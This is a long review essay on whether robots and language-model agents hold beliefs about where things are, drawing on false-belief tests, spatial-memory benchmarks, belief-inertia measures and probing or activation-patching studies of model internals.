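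Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's internal states, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. They add that a representation needn't be a direct effect of what it represents. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, although a drop in air pressure causes them both. They also argue that a capable model could form hypotheses about what produced its text, just as scientists infer microscopic objects from what they can observe. They cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues in which models trained on sequences from a hidden process developed internal representations of that process. Goldstein and Levinstein don't have a firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult, but they doubt that the objection shows it couldn't.

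Finally, they reply that the objection doesn't apply to a model that also receives images. A vision-language model represents a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in the same internal space and processes both with much the same kind of network.

The chain through other people's writing can explain how a model's word "drawer" comes to refer to drawers in general, but not how the model could have a belief about this drawer this morning. Nobody had written about this morning when the model was trained. A message from a nurse would give the model that information, so even a model that only reads text could represent these particular pills as being in this particular drawer. But if the nurse was mistaken, a text-only model would have to wait for someone to tell it so, while a robot could check the drawer with its camera.

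### When a robot has sensors but uses them badly

Engineers usually train a vision-language model on text and pictures before anyone connects it to a robot. *ENACT* (2025) tested what such models understand about acting in the world. In one task, the models were given the actions in a household activity and had to put jumbled first-person views of it in order. In another, they were given the views in order and had to arrange the actions. They were consistently better at arranging the actions. They also favoured right-handed actions and did worse when the camera's lens or viewpoint differed from human vision. A hospital robot with a wide-angle camera at knee height may therefore interpret its images less accurately than a person would expect.

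Robot models trained to turn images and instructions directly into movement can have the opposite fault of relying on the image and neglecting the words. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced the instructions to one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, with blanks. The model's success rate barely changed on a set of tasks with different objects, and fell significantly only on longer tasks. *LangForce* (2026) trained a similar model without any instructions. That model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could usually tell from the picture what to do.

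*LA4VLA* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers kept the instruction the same but swapped the image for one associated with movement in the opposite direction. The model's predicted movement changed with the image, and opposite instructions no longer led to clearly different movements.

These failures affect what we can say about the robot's goals. Suppose that whenever the robot saw the pill cabinet in training, the correct action was to open the second drawer. The robot would then fetch the pills whenever it saw the cabinet, and it would look as though it wanted to carry out the nurse's order. She could find out whether it did by asking for bandages from the third drawer.

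General-purpose models have recently done much better. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 14 of them a single colour camera and a set of basic movements, with no extra training, and let them choose every action. The best models beat the published scores and came close to or surpassed a human tester on samples of 100 episodes from six tests, which covered navigation and answering questions about a place. Adding a program that builds a map while tracking the robot's position raised success to 88% on a test of following written directions through a building. The same models did substantially worse inside existing navigation systems that follow a fixed sequence of steps.

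A single tester is a weak standard for human performance, but the results are enough to refute the idea that a model trained without a body can't learn to use one. They also show that the same model can use a camera well or badly depending on the program around it. We therefore can't infer much about whether a robot has beliefs from the fact that it has a camera. We have to test whether what it sees changes what it does.

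### Sensing the inside as well as the outside

The robot senses the ward through cameras and microphones. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025; published in *Neuron* in 2026), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the surroundings, from internal embodiment, a persistent model of the agent's own internal state. A human body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits, and signals about these conditions influence what a person attends to, remembers and does.

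The proposal is to give models internal variables, such as energy and heat stress, that change over time and alter the value of each action. Neuroscience News' *AI Body Gap*, which carries the university's announcement, also lists uncertainty, processing load and confidence, and says the variables needn't copy human biology. One suggested test is to give an agent a falling energy level and check whether it rests or looks for "food" even when this interferes with its task.

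A hospital robot that returns to its charger whenever its battery reaches 10% has internal sensing no more complex than a thermostat's. Kadambi and colleagues envision internal sensing that would affect many more decisions. A robot low on charge might prefer the short corridor, put off an errand that could wait, or ask a coworker to take over.

Kadambi and colleagues' main illustration is a picture of about a dozen dots placed at a person's joints. People readily see a human figure, but Gemini 2.0 identified it as a constellation. Later models recognised the upright figure but failed when the researchers turned it by 20 degrees. The researchers connect such failures with the lack of a body. But the later models improved without gaining a body, and the researchers expect more training and better designs to bring further progress. They also say that newborns, who have never walked, can recognise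 these figures.

The authors have not compared a robot that monitors itself with one that doesn't. They mention experiments in which simple learning agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked, but those agents weren't language models. In McNulty's *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (2026), Kadambi says today's systems have no built-in penalties to restrain them. That may be a good reason to build such penalties in, but it doesn't show that a robot needs them to believe something about a drawer.

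Internal monitoring could still improve the robot's beliefs. If the robot kept track of how sure it was about the pills, it would know when to look again before telling a nurse they were there. It could also have a goal that came from its own condition rather than from an order, such as protecting an overheated motor. But delivering the pills is just as much a goal in the functional sense, even though it came from an order.

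### Seeing a mind in a robot

A body may also make people more willing to say that a machine has a mind, whether or not it has one. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of this tendency, many of which used the humanoid robot iCub. In at least one, a person partly controlled the robot from a distance, so the participants were not judging an independent machine. A machine also doesn't need a body for people to think about it in this way. In games of rock, paper, scissors against a computer, believing that the opponent was rational was enough to activate the brain network that people use to think about other minds.

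Pisaneschi and colleagues want to separate the effect of a robot's words from that of its looks and movements. They built a simulated wheeled robot that doesn't resemble a person. When it travels to a shelf in a bookshop, for example, a language model can describe the trip in terms of beliefs and intentions, of purposes, or of coordinates and motor commands. Participants would watch the same recording with one of these commentaries or with none, then say what they thought the robot believed or wanted. The recording needs to be the same because the model also uses the style of explanation as an input when it chooses the robot's actions, so changing the style could change the robot's behaviour.

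The sample conversations give good reason to doubt the robot's commentary. When a user said that the robot looked dirty and should go to the sink, the robot replied that it seemed to need a quick wash. But its store of beliefs has no category for dirt, only for things like its position, its abilities and the user's intentions. The technical commentary is no more reliable. On the way to one shelf, the robot announced a command that gave the shelf's coordinates as speeds.

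Pisaneschi and colleagues have so far only designed the experiment and given examples. They conclude that researchers can manipulate how people attribute mental states, but they haven't tested any participants yet. If people do attribute more beliefs to the robot when it says "I believe", we will have learned something about the people rather than the robot, since the robot in the recording does exactly the same thing either way.

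## Can it keep track of where things are, and notice when they have moved?

How a robot acts after someone moves things without its knowledge is better evidence of belief than what it says about itself. Schwitzgebel suggests giving his nurse's assistant robot the false-belief test from developmental psychology. In the children's version, someone moves an object while a character in a story is away, and the child says where the character will look for it. Here the robot takes the character's place, having left the pills in the second drawer yesterday, and someone moves them to the fourth overnight.

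### The moved-pills test

A robot that believes* the pills are in the second drawer should go there, and send others there, until it finds the drawer empty. It should then start asking and searching, and stop going to that drawer for the pills or telling the nurses they are there.

Going to the wrong drawer is evidence that the robot keeps track of where the pills are. The pills are no longer in that drawer, so their presence can't explain the trip. The natural explanation is that something in the robot still represents them as being there. If it went straight to the fourth drawer, we would suspect that it had seen the move or that the pill box carried a radio tag.

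The trip alone is weak evidence, though, because a machine that opens the second drawer every morning, whatever it has seen, would make the same trip. An experimenter can rule this out by letting the robot watch a nurse put the pills in a different drawer on some days. The robot's response to finding the drawer empty is stronger evidence, because the robot has to connect what the camera shows now with something it recorded a day ago, and then change both what it says and where it goes.

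### How much should one empty drawer change?

Engineers call the robot's situation partial observability: it sees only part of its surroundings at any time and must remember or infer the rest. Ideally, it would give a probability to every possible layout of the ward and update these probabilities with each observation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, write this standard as

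B(S) ≈ P(S | h)

where S is a layout, h is the history of what the agent has observed and done, and B(S) is the probability that the agent gives to that layout.

Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that the pills are in the second drawer. Its camera misses them 20% of the time when they are there, perhaps because of bad light, and never mistakes anything else for them. It opens the drawer and doesn't see them. There are two ways this could happen. The pills could be there and the camera could have missed them, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Or they could be somewhere else, which has a probability of 0.1. The robot should therefore now believe that they are in the drawer with probability

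0.18 / (0.18 + 0.1) ≈ 0.64

So a robot can reasonably think the pills are probably still there after one failed look, but it should look again. If the second look also fails, the probability that they are there falls to 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.1), or about 0.26.

This assumes the two looks are independent. If a box of gloves is covering the pills, a second picture from the same angle will fail for the same reason as the first, and the probability should stay close to 0.64. The robot would learn more by moving the box.

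As the second drawer becomes less likely, the other places become more likely. If the pills were equally likely to be in any of five other places, two failed looks raise the probability of each from 0.02 to about 0.15. The second drawer, at 0.26, is still the most likely single place, even though the pills are probably not in it. A record that holds only one location can't represent both facts.

A robot should also become less sure of where something is the longer it goes without seeing it. If there is a 5% chance each hour that someone will move the pills, a robot that was certain where they were should be only about 66% sure after eight hours away.

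### A robot whose confidence faded

*Grounded Situation Models for Robots* (Mavridis and Roy, 2005) described an earlier robot that did something similar. It was an arm with cameras around its gripper that worked at a table and talked about the objects on it. For each object, it stored the probability that the object was on each small patch of the table. While the object was in view, the robot assigned nearly all the probability to one patch. When the cameras turned away, a program kept spreading the probability to neighbouring patches, because someone might have moved the object. It spread the probabilities for colour and shape much more slowly, because those rarely change.

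The robot's answers depended on how it had spread the probability over the table. If the likeliest region had a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, it said that the object was "most probably" there. If the probabilities were nearly equal, it said "I have no idea". When someone told it that there was a blue object on the left, it spread the probability evenly over the left side of the table, then narrowed it to a point once the camera found the object.

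Mavridis and Roy set the thresholds by hand. Their robot understood only a few kinds of sentence and treated what people told it as certain. A language-model robot can discuss almost anything, but it may have no explicit record of where things are. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a simulated robot could look around, move, grab and place things, but no program updated a database after each action. The language model had to work out the current state of the world from the text so far. *HoloAgent-0* (2026) describes a system with an explicit map, which changes when new sensor readings conflict with it, when the robot moves something, or when a user corrects it. After a failed trip, the system can also add evidence of a blockage to its record of the route, so a hospital robot with this design could remember the trolley in the short corridor.

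### Exploring three rooms

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested how well general-purpose models learn the layout of a place. Their main scenes had three connected rooms with four objects in each. The model knew how many rooms there were and what the objects were called, but not where anything was. Its only task was to explore until it knew the layout, in at most 20 steps. It could go to an object in view, turn, observe what was within a 90-degree field of view, or stop. It could also ask for an object's exact coordinates for an extra penalty, but the models rarely did.

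Every scene came in a text version and a visual version. In the text version, an observation might read "chair, front-left, near". In the visual version, it was a computer-generated image, and the model also had reference pictures that showed what different distances looked like and which side of each object was the front. If a model does well with text and badly with images of the same rooms, it probably has trouble getting information out of the images.

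The model then answered nine kinds of question. Five were about routes, such as what it would see after a given series of moves. Four required something more like a map, such as giving the coordinates of every object. For comparison, the researchers wrote simple programs that toured the rooms, and gave the models the observations from those tours so that the models didn't have to decide where to look. The table gives the average percentage score across the nine kinds of question.

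| | Images, exploring | Images, shown a tour | Text, exploring | Text, shown a tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 57.1 | 72.0 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6 | 43.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 |
| People | 96.4 | not tested | 86.7 | not tested |

Only three people were tested, on five scenes of each kind, but they did far better than the models in the visual world. The people did better with images than with text, while all the models did much better with text.

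The models also explored inefficiently. In the visual world they took about 14 to 20 steps on average, while the scripted program took about nine and people took about ten. GPT-5.2 tended to head for any new door as soon as it saw one, before it had finished exploring the current room, and it often stopped too early. Gemini 3 Pro usually turned on the spot to scan a room before moving on, much as the program did, and it lost only about three points by exploring for itself. Both models lost more points by exploring for themselves when there were four rooms instead of three.

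All three models have newer successors, so these scores are better evidence of where the difficulties lie than of what a robot could do today. One difficulty for a robot is knowing what it hasn't seen yet. A hospital robot that rushes past half the ward may answer questions about the other half correctly and still not know where the trolley is.

### Belief inertia

At each step, the researchers also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write down a cognitive map, a record of where things are that doesn't depend on where the viewer is standing. The map gave coordinates and a facing direction for every object seen so far. In the visual world, GPT-5.2 scored 72.4% for the positions of objects when they first came into view, but only 42.0% for positions on its final map. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the drop, because the final score also falls if the model never finds an object. But a separate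 check showed that the recorded position of an object often became less accurate from one step to the next, even in the text world. Changes of belief without new evidence are a problem of stability, which needs separate tests.

The researchers then ran their own version of the moved-pills test. After the model had finished exploring, they moved or turned four of the 12 objects. The model kept its record of the first tour and had to explore again to find out what had changed. Its task was to find the changes, so it had a warning that Schwitzgebel's robot doesn't get.

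Belief inertia is failure to replace an old belief about a location after observing that it no longer holds. A wrong answer isn't enough to show it, because the model might simply have misjudged the new position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore measured whether the error pointed back towards the old belief:

inertia = cos θ × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

θ is the angle between two arrows that start at the object's true new position. One points to the model's estimate before the move, and the other points to its current estimate. The value of cos θ is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The other factor lowers the score when the two estimates are far apart. In that factor, d is the distance between the estimates, and σ is the model's typical error for objects that stayed put.

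Suppose the robot believes the pills are at the left end of a shelf, and someone moves them four metres to the right. The robot looks again and places them one metre from the left end. Both arrows point left, so cos θ is 1, and if σ is one metre, the inertia is about 0.61. If the robot had instead placed them at the right distance along the shelf but one metre too high, the arrows would be at right angles and the inertia would be 0. Errors like this, which have nothing to do with the old belief, should give an average inertia of about zero.

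For objects that turned, the measure is the share of cases in which the model gave the same facing direction as before. In the table, the identification scores combine missed changes and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. The position inertia is multiplied by 100.

| | Moved objects identified | Turned objects identified | Inertia, position | Inertia, facing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 98.4 | 97.9 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
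| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 98.8 | 98.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2, images | 68.0 | 14.3 | 34.7 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 82.5 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 51.1 |

Both models identified nearly every change and mostly gave up their old beliefs when they worked with text, but they did much worse with images. GPT-5.2 also took an average of 6.2 steps looking around after it had seen the last changed object in the image world, compared with about half a step in the text world.

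The figures for facing are the most dramatic but are weak evidence of inertia, because during the first tour the same models could rarely tell from an image which way an object faced. A model that can't see that a chair has turned has no new evidence about it, so repeating its earlier answer is reasonable. The figures for position are stronger evidence, because the models judged positions fairly well when they first saw an object. Gemini 3 Pro's inertia was less than half of GPT-5.2's, so some models have this fault more than others. Since both models revised well from text, most of the trouble seems to arise in getting information from the picture into the record.

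### Is the map the belief?

These results depend on maps that the models wrote on request. A nurse may draw a bad plan of her ward and still find every cabinet in the dark, because the plan is a report of what she believes, and she can report accurate beliefs poorly.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they gave the models a correct map, scores on the questions rose to about 95%, so the format of the map leaves out little that matters. When they asked the models to write their own map before answering, scores fell slightly. If the written map had contained all the information the model was using, writing it first shouldn't have lowered the scores. They conclude that the models' internal information is richer or more accurate than what the models write down, and call the difference an externalization gap.

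The maps still carry information about the belief. Models with more accurate maps tended to give better answers, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.65 in the visual world and 0.42 and 0.47 in the text world. Squaring these correlations shows that map accuracy accounts for about a sixth to two fifths of the variance in scores. The map is therefore useful for diagnosis, but a model could still write one thing and act on another.

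A model could also write a new map each time by rereading its observations, without keeping one in between. This wouldn't matter much to Schwitzgebel, because belief* is the tendency to give the right answers and make the right movements, and writing a map is one more answer. A representationalist would want to find the state that produces the movements, perhaps by decoding a map from the model's internal activations. On either view, the written map needs to be checked against behaviour. If the robot's map shows the pills in the fourth drawer but the robot then rolls to the second, the map doesn't show what guides its movements.

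### Following what is out of sight

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. A stricter test of this understanding is following a hidden object as it moves. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and swaps the cups around. Once the ball is hidden, no single frame of a video of the game shows where it is, so the viewer has to remember its position and update it at every swap.

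*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on this. Guessing among three places gives 33%. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 26% and 42% when they had to answer at once. When GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could write out their reasoning first, they scored between 84% and 100% on the short games. With 16 swaps of the cups, GPT-6 Sol still scored 78%, but Claude Opus 5.5 fell to 34%, no better than guessing.

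Ye and colleagues' explanation is that each swap has to build on the result of the one before. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it has to produce a word. Writing "the ball is now on the left" lets it start the next step from there. They also altered a small model so that its layers could carry a result forward from one moment of the video to the next. After training, it gave the right answer in 91% of the 16-swap games without writing anything down. The limit therefore comes from a particular design, which engineers can change.

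The robot would face the same problem if a pharmacist rearranged three identical pill boxes in front of it. It would do better if it made a note after every move. It would also have to keep track of which box was which, and that seems to be especially hard. In *GeoMind* (2026), agents controlling a robot arm failed 69% of tasks in which they had to pick a target after the scene had changed, and 85% when the target had to be the same object they had identified before the change. These figures don't separate choosing the wrong object from handling the right one clumsily, so we can't count every failure as a failure of belief.

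Models struggle to keep track of objects from images over longer periods too. In *SpaMEM*, Liao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) added, placed and removed objects in simulated houses over sequences of 25 steps or more. Open-source models tracked the objects well when given a correct written history, but their performance collapsed when they had to remember everything from the images. Adding depth information hardly helped, so the researchers think the main difficulty is keeping a lasting record and updating it.

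### Acting on an old record

A robot has to use the information in its record, not just have it there. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives models a history of events in a simulated home, then a task that depends on it. In one example, a book moves from the bed to a box and then to the desk, amid many unrelated events. The model then has to fetch the book, and going back to the bed counts as an error. In other tasks, a drawer turned out to be locked, and the model should not try it again.

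The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 64.2% of tasks on average across four types. Of 400 failures the researchers examined, 61.3% began when a model acted on a memory that its own history contradicted. Models given the complete history received it as text, with only the final image, so errors in reading images are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adding a separate memory program raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 23.6 points. The program replaced "on the bed" with "on the desk" as soon as the book moved, and it kept other records too. On the functional view, this is a good way to improve a robot's beliefs, because a belief can belong to the whole system, including the memory program.

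*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) sets up a more direct conflict between memory and observation. A model had to cross a grid of ice with deadly holes. It received the current layout of the whole grid and an older written note about each of the 64 squares. About one note in seven was false because some squares had since changed. The model could ignore the notes and rely on the current layout.

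GPT-4o, now an old model, died in 74.4% of attempts with the notes and 28.0% without them. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 49.6% and 30.0%. Qwen3.6-Plus was much less affected, at 12% and 8%. GPT-4o was good at spotting false notes when Sun and Zhang made that a separate task and described the grid in text. Removing the notes it had flagged cut its death rate to 31.6%. So it could detect the conflict when asked, but often failed to account for it when choosing a move.

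A hospital robot with this fault would tell a nurse that the second drawer was empty and then roll back to it. It would pass the moved-pills test on what it said but fail on what it did. Schwitzgebel would probably call this an in-between case, and an engineer would want to know why the newer information had so little effect on its movement.

When the models had to find false notes by comparing them with a picture of the grid, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GLM-5.1 scored 0.07. GLM-5.1 rejected notes that called a square safe about as often when the square was still safe as when it had become a hole. The picture apparently made almost no difference to its answers, although it explained them fluently and never expressed doubt.

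### When an old location is still worth keeping

A robot can avoid belief inertia by always replacing an object's old location with the latest one, but the latest one can also go out of date. *Beyond the Remembered World* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which a robot looking for a cup goes to the pantry rack where it last saw the cup and finds the rack empty. A system that predicts where objects have probably moved sends the robot to an office instead, and the cup is there.

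*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) tested whether older sightings of objects help a robot find them in three households over 50 days. Twice, someone's illness changed the routine, and certain objects turned up in different rooms. One of the simplest memories kept every room where the robot had seen an object and relied on the most recent sightings. With this memory, the robot found the moved objects within three rooms only 23% of the time on the first day of the first illness. That rose to 85% on the first day of the second illness, because the memory still held the sightings from the first.

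The researchers then reran the test without letting the robot keep any sightings from the first illness. On the first day of the second illness, its success rates in the three households fell from 78%, 100% and 64% to 22%, 0% and 45%. A hospital robot that finds the pills in the fourth drawer should therefore stop expecting them in the second, but remember that they used to be there so that it can try that drawer first if the ward goes back to its old routine.

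## Do the model's internal states guide what it does?

An engineer can check which drawer is listed in the robot's memory file, but that entry doesn't affect the robot's actions if the language model doesn't use it. Researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, to find out what information it has while it chooses an action.

### How a probe works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. At every layer, the model can also add information from earlier tokens to the list. By the last layer, the final token's list has to contain whatever the model needs to predict the next word.

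A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from these activations. Suppose engineers want to know whether the hospital robot's model represents which of four drawers holds the pills. They run the model through thousands of errands, save the activations from one layer each time, and label them with the correct drawer. They train the probe to predict the drawer from the activations, then test it on new errands. The probe's only input is the activations, so if its predictions are right much more than a quarter of the time, the activations must contain information about the drawer.

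A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. A non-linear probe can combine them in more complicated ways, so it finds information that a linear one misses. But a powerful probe may also compute an answer that the model itself never computed.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Mud on a nurse's shoes may reveal which entrance she came through, but she doesn't look at her shoes to find her way back. Similarly, the words "second drawer" in a prompt will probably leave a trace in the activations whether or not that trace affects where the robot goes.

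A probe can also pick up the wrong information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right over 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had apparently learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

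### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is more belief-like the better it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the information a probe decodes to be mostly true where we would expect the model to know the truth. If the robot has just watched a nurse put the pills in the second drawer, the probe should output "second drawer". Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs because these should help explain the model's successes. Once a probe works in clear cases, engineers can use it to look for false beliefs. But if nurses always name the drawer they are using, a probe could be perfectly accurate even if it only detected which drawer someone mentioned last.

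A coherent representation doesn't depend on wording. The probe should give the same reading for "the pills are in the second drawer" and "the second drawer contains the pills", and the opposite reading for "the pills are not in the second drawer". It should also work for combined claims, such as "the pills are in the second drawer and the trolley is in the short corridor". Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a model could coherently represent what the night nurse believes.

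Uniformity means that the same method of decoding works across subjects, so a probe trained on drawers can also read whether a corridor is blocked. The requirement is partly practical, because if every subject had its own code, engineers couldn't discover what the model believed about subjects they hadn't tested. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, the pattern that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative sentences.

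Finally, the model has to use the representation as a belief. Engineers could test this by altering the activations so that the probe reads "third drawer", then seeing what the robot does. The right result depends on the robot's goal. If it is fetching the pills, it should go to the third drawer, but if it is trying to keep them from a thief, it should send him to a different one. This makes use harder to test for beliefs than for something like grammar, where changing a noun's representation from plural to singular should change "are" to "is".

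Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models on all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied material found directions that stayed consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This is good evidence that language models can have belief-like representations of whether statements are true. A robot also needs to represent where things are and use those representations to guide its movements.

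### Following a model through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to move a marker through a grid of open squares and walls to a goal square by the shortest route it could find. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI model whose weights are public, so they could record its activations. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and chose up, down, left or right.

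A standard search program calculated the best moves for comparison. The model chose well in small, open grids and less well in large ones with many walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as favouring moves to the right.

The researchers also tested whether other objects could distract the model from its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, so that the key had no use, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a key that had no use. The model collected that key 67% of the time. If the key had made no difference, the model would presumably have taken each path about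 half the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, slightly less often than the 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that collecting keys brings progress in games. The instructions may have contributed too, since they explained at length how keys open doors. Either way, reaching the goal square wasn't the only thing influencing the model's moves. A hospital robot with the same fault might stop to collect the cabinet key even though the cabinet was already open.

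### The map inside the model

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as open, a wall, the goal or the marker's position. The probe's classifications of all the squares formed a cognitive map. This map didn't depend on the model's ability to report what it represented, unlike the maps that Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked models to write.

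The non-linear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. In 11×11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, and it was poor at identifying walls. But its top predictions for the marker and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions, even in the largest grids.

After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but a probe for planned moves became better at predicting the next move. It was right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings to selecting an action. However, the model may not have lost the map, because the second set of activations came from later tokens, where the model can still use information stored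 at earlier ones.

### Did it want the goal but have a false map?

Suppose the robot wants to deliver the pills but turns away from the cabinet. If its internal map puts the cabinet on the wrong side of the ward, we can attribute the mistake to a false belief rather than a different goal.

Arghal and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind by calculating the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were best on the map. They conclude that many failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

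| Grid size | Moves that were best in the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

A wrong map can make a mistake look like a good move by chance. Suppose the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, and the model goes left. If a map unrelated to the model placed the goal in a random diagonal direction, left would look like a good move half the time, because it leads toward the goal in two of the four directions. If only one of the four moves is best, as often happens in a maze, a random map would make the mistake look like the best move about a quarter of the time.

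In grids with few walls, 88.4% of the model's mistakes made sense given the decoded maps, although there weren't many mistakes. In the mazes, only 37.4% did. It is uncertain how many would make sense by chance, because the decoded maps were far from random, and fewer mistakes make sense on a nearly correct map than on a random one. A better comparison would use maps with errors of the same size in random directions, but Arghal and colleagues don't report one.

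A more serious problem with the inference is that the decoded map predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did, 82.5% of the time compared with about 87%. If the model was acting on a false map and the probe read that map correctly, the decoded map should have predicted the moves better. The researchers' figures also imply that in the 15×15 grids, about 13% of all moves were best only on the decoded map, and about 13% were best only in the real grid. In the 7×7 grids, the shares were about 1% and 9%. So some of the errors in the maps probably come from the probe, not the model.

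Arghal and colleagues suggest that using only the most likely position for the marker and the goal ignores the model's uncertainty. When they used the three, five or ten most likely positions instead, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. This may be because the model was planning for several possible positions. But each extra position also gives a move another way to count as correct, so this result also needs to be compared with chance.

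The model could also have had the right information and failed to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this possibility with the same model in a 9×9 grid containing a key and a door. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its situation, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each possible next situation. They then measured how far each move fell short of the best one available given that belief:

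belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

For example, suppose the hospital robot assigns a 70% probability to the pills being in the second drawer and 30% to the fourth, and finding them is worth 10 points. Going to the second drawer has an expected value of 7, and going to the fourth has 3. If the robot goes to the fourth, the gap is 4. If it goes to the second, the gap is zero, even if the pills turn out to be in the fourth. The gap therefore measures whether an action fits the robot's belief, regardless of whether that belief is true.

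When Okcu and colleagues made the model choose before it had reasoned, the average gap was 0.467. After reasoning it was 0.268, so the moves fitted the decoded belief better, even though that belief had become less precise. The estimates of what the model valued predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the gap, especially before reasoning, may therefore come from errors in these estimates.

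In three failures that Okcu and colleagues looked at, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly said, when they asked it separately, that the way was blocked, so a false map can't explain those mistakes.

### Changing a location and watching the action

The evidence so far is mostly correlational. The maps that a probe reads from the model's activations tend to agree with the model's moves, but both come from the same grid, so they could agree even if the model never used the part of its activations that the probe reads. An experimenter can test whether the model uses that part by changing the location represented there, keeping the prompt the same, and checking whether the moves change.

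Arghal and colleagues tried this with activation patching. They ran the model on two grids that differed only in where the marker or the goal was, then copied activations from one run into the other. If the model relied on those activations, its move should have changed to suit the other grid. They patched three layers, one at a time, at several points in the prompt, including those where the probes had decoded the map. The move didn't change in any of 456 attempts, but it did change when they patched all the layers at once.

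The model may still have used the location when the edits failed, since many layers may have held the same information and the unaltered copies may have outweighed the altered one. The success is also hard to interpret, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to giving the model a different grid. Okcu and colleagues likewise found that editing activations gave only limited control over the action. Replacing part of the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision worked much better, and the model's choice followed the new text. If a robot writes notes to itself, changing a note may redirect it more effectively than changing its activations.

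Editing internal states has also changed other models' answers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that patching the middle layers of a language model shifted its answers towards the path that would follow from a different position. Removing the features most important for spatial tasks lowered accuracy by 29% on questions about orientation, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal code for the position of an object in a real photograph by adding the code for "far right". This made the model more likely to say that the object was on the right.

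These models were answering questions, so the edit may have changed only their choice of word, not the location they represented. This concern is greatest for *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), which added a direction such as "right" to the activations immediately before the model named an object's location. This could make the word "right" more likely without changing where the model represented the object.

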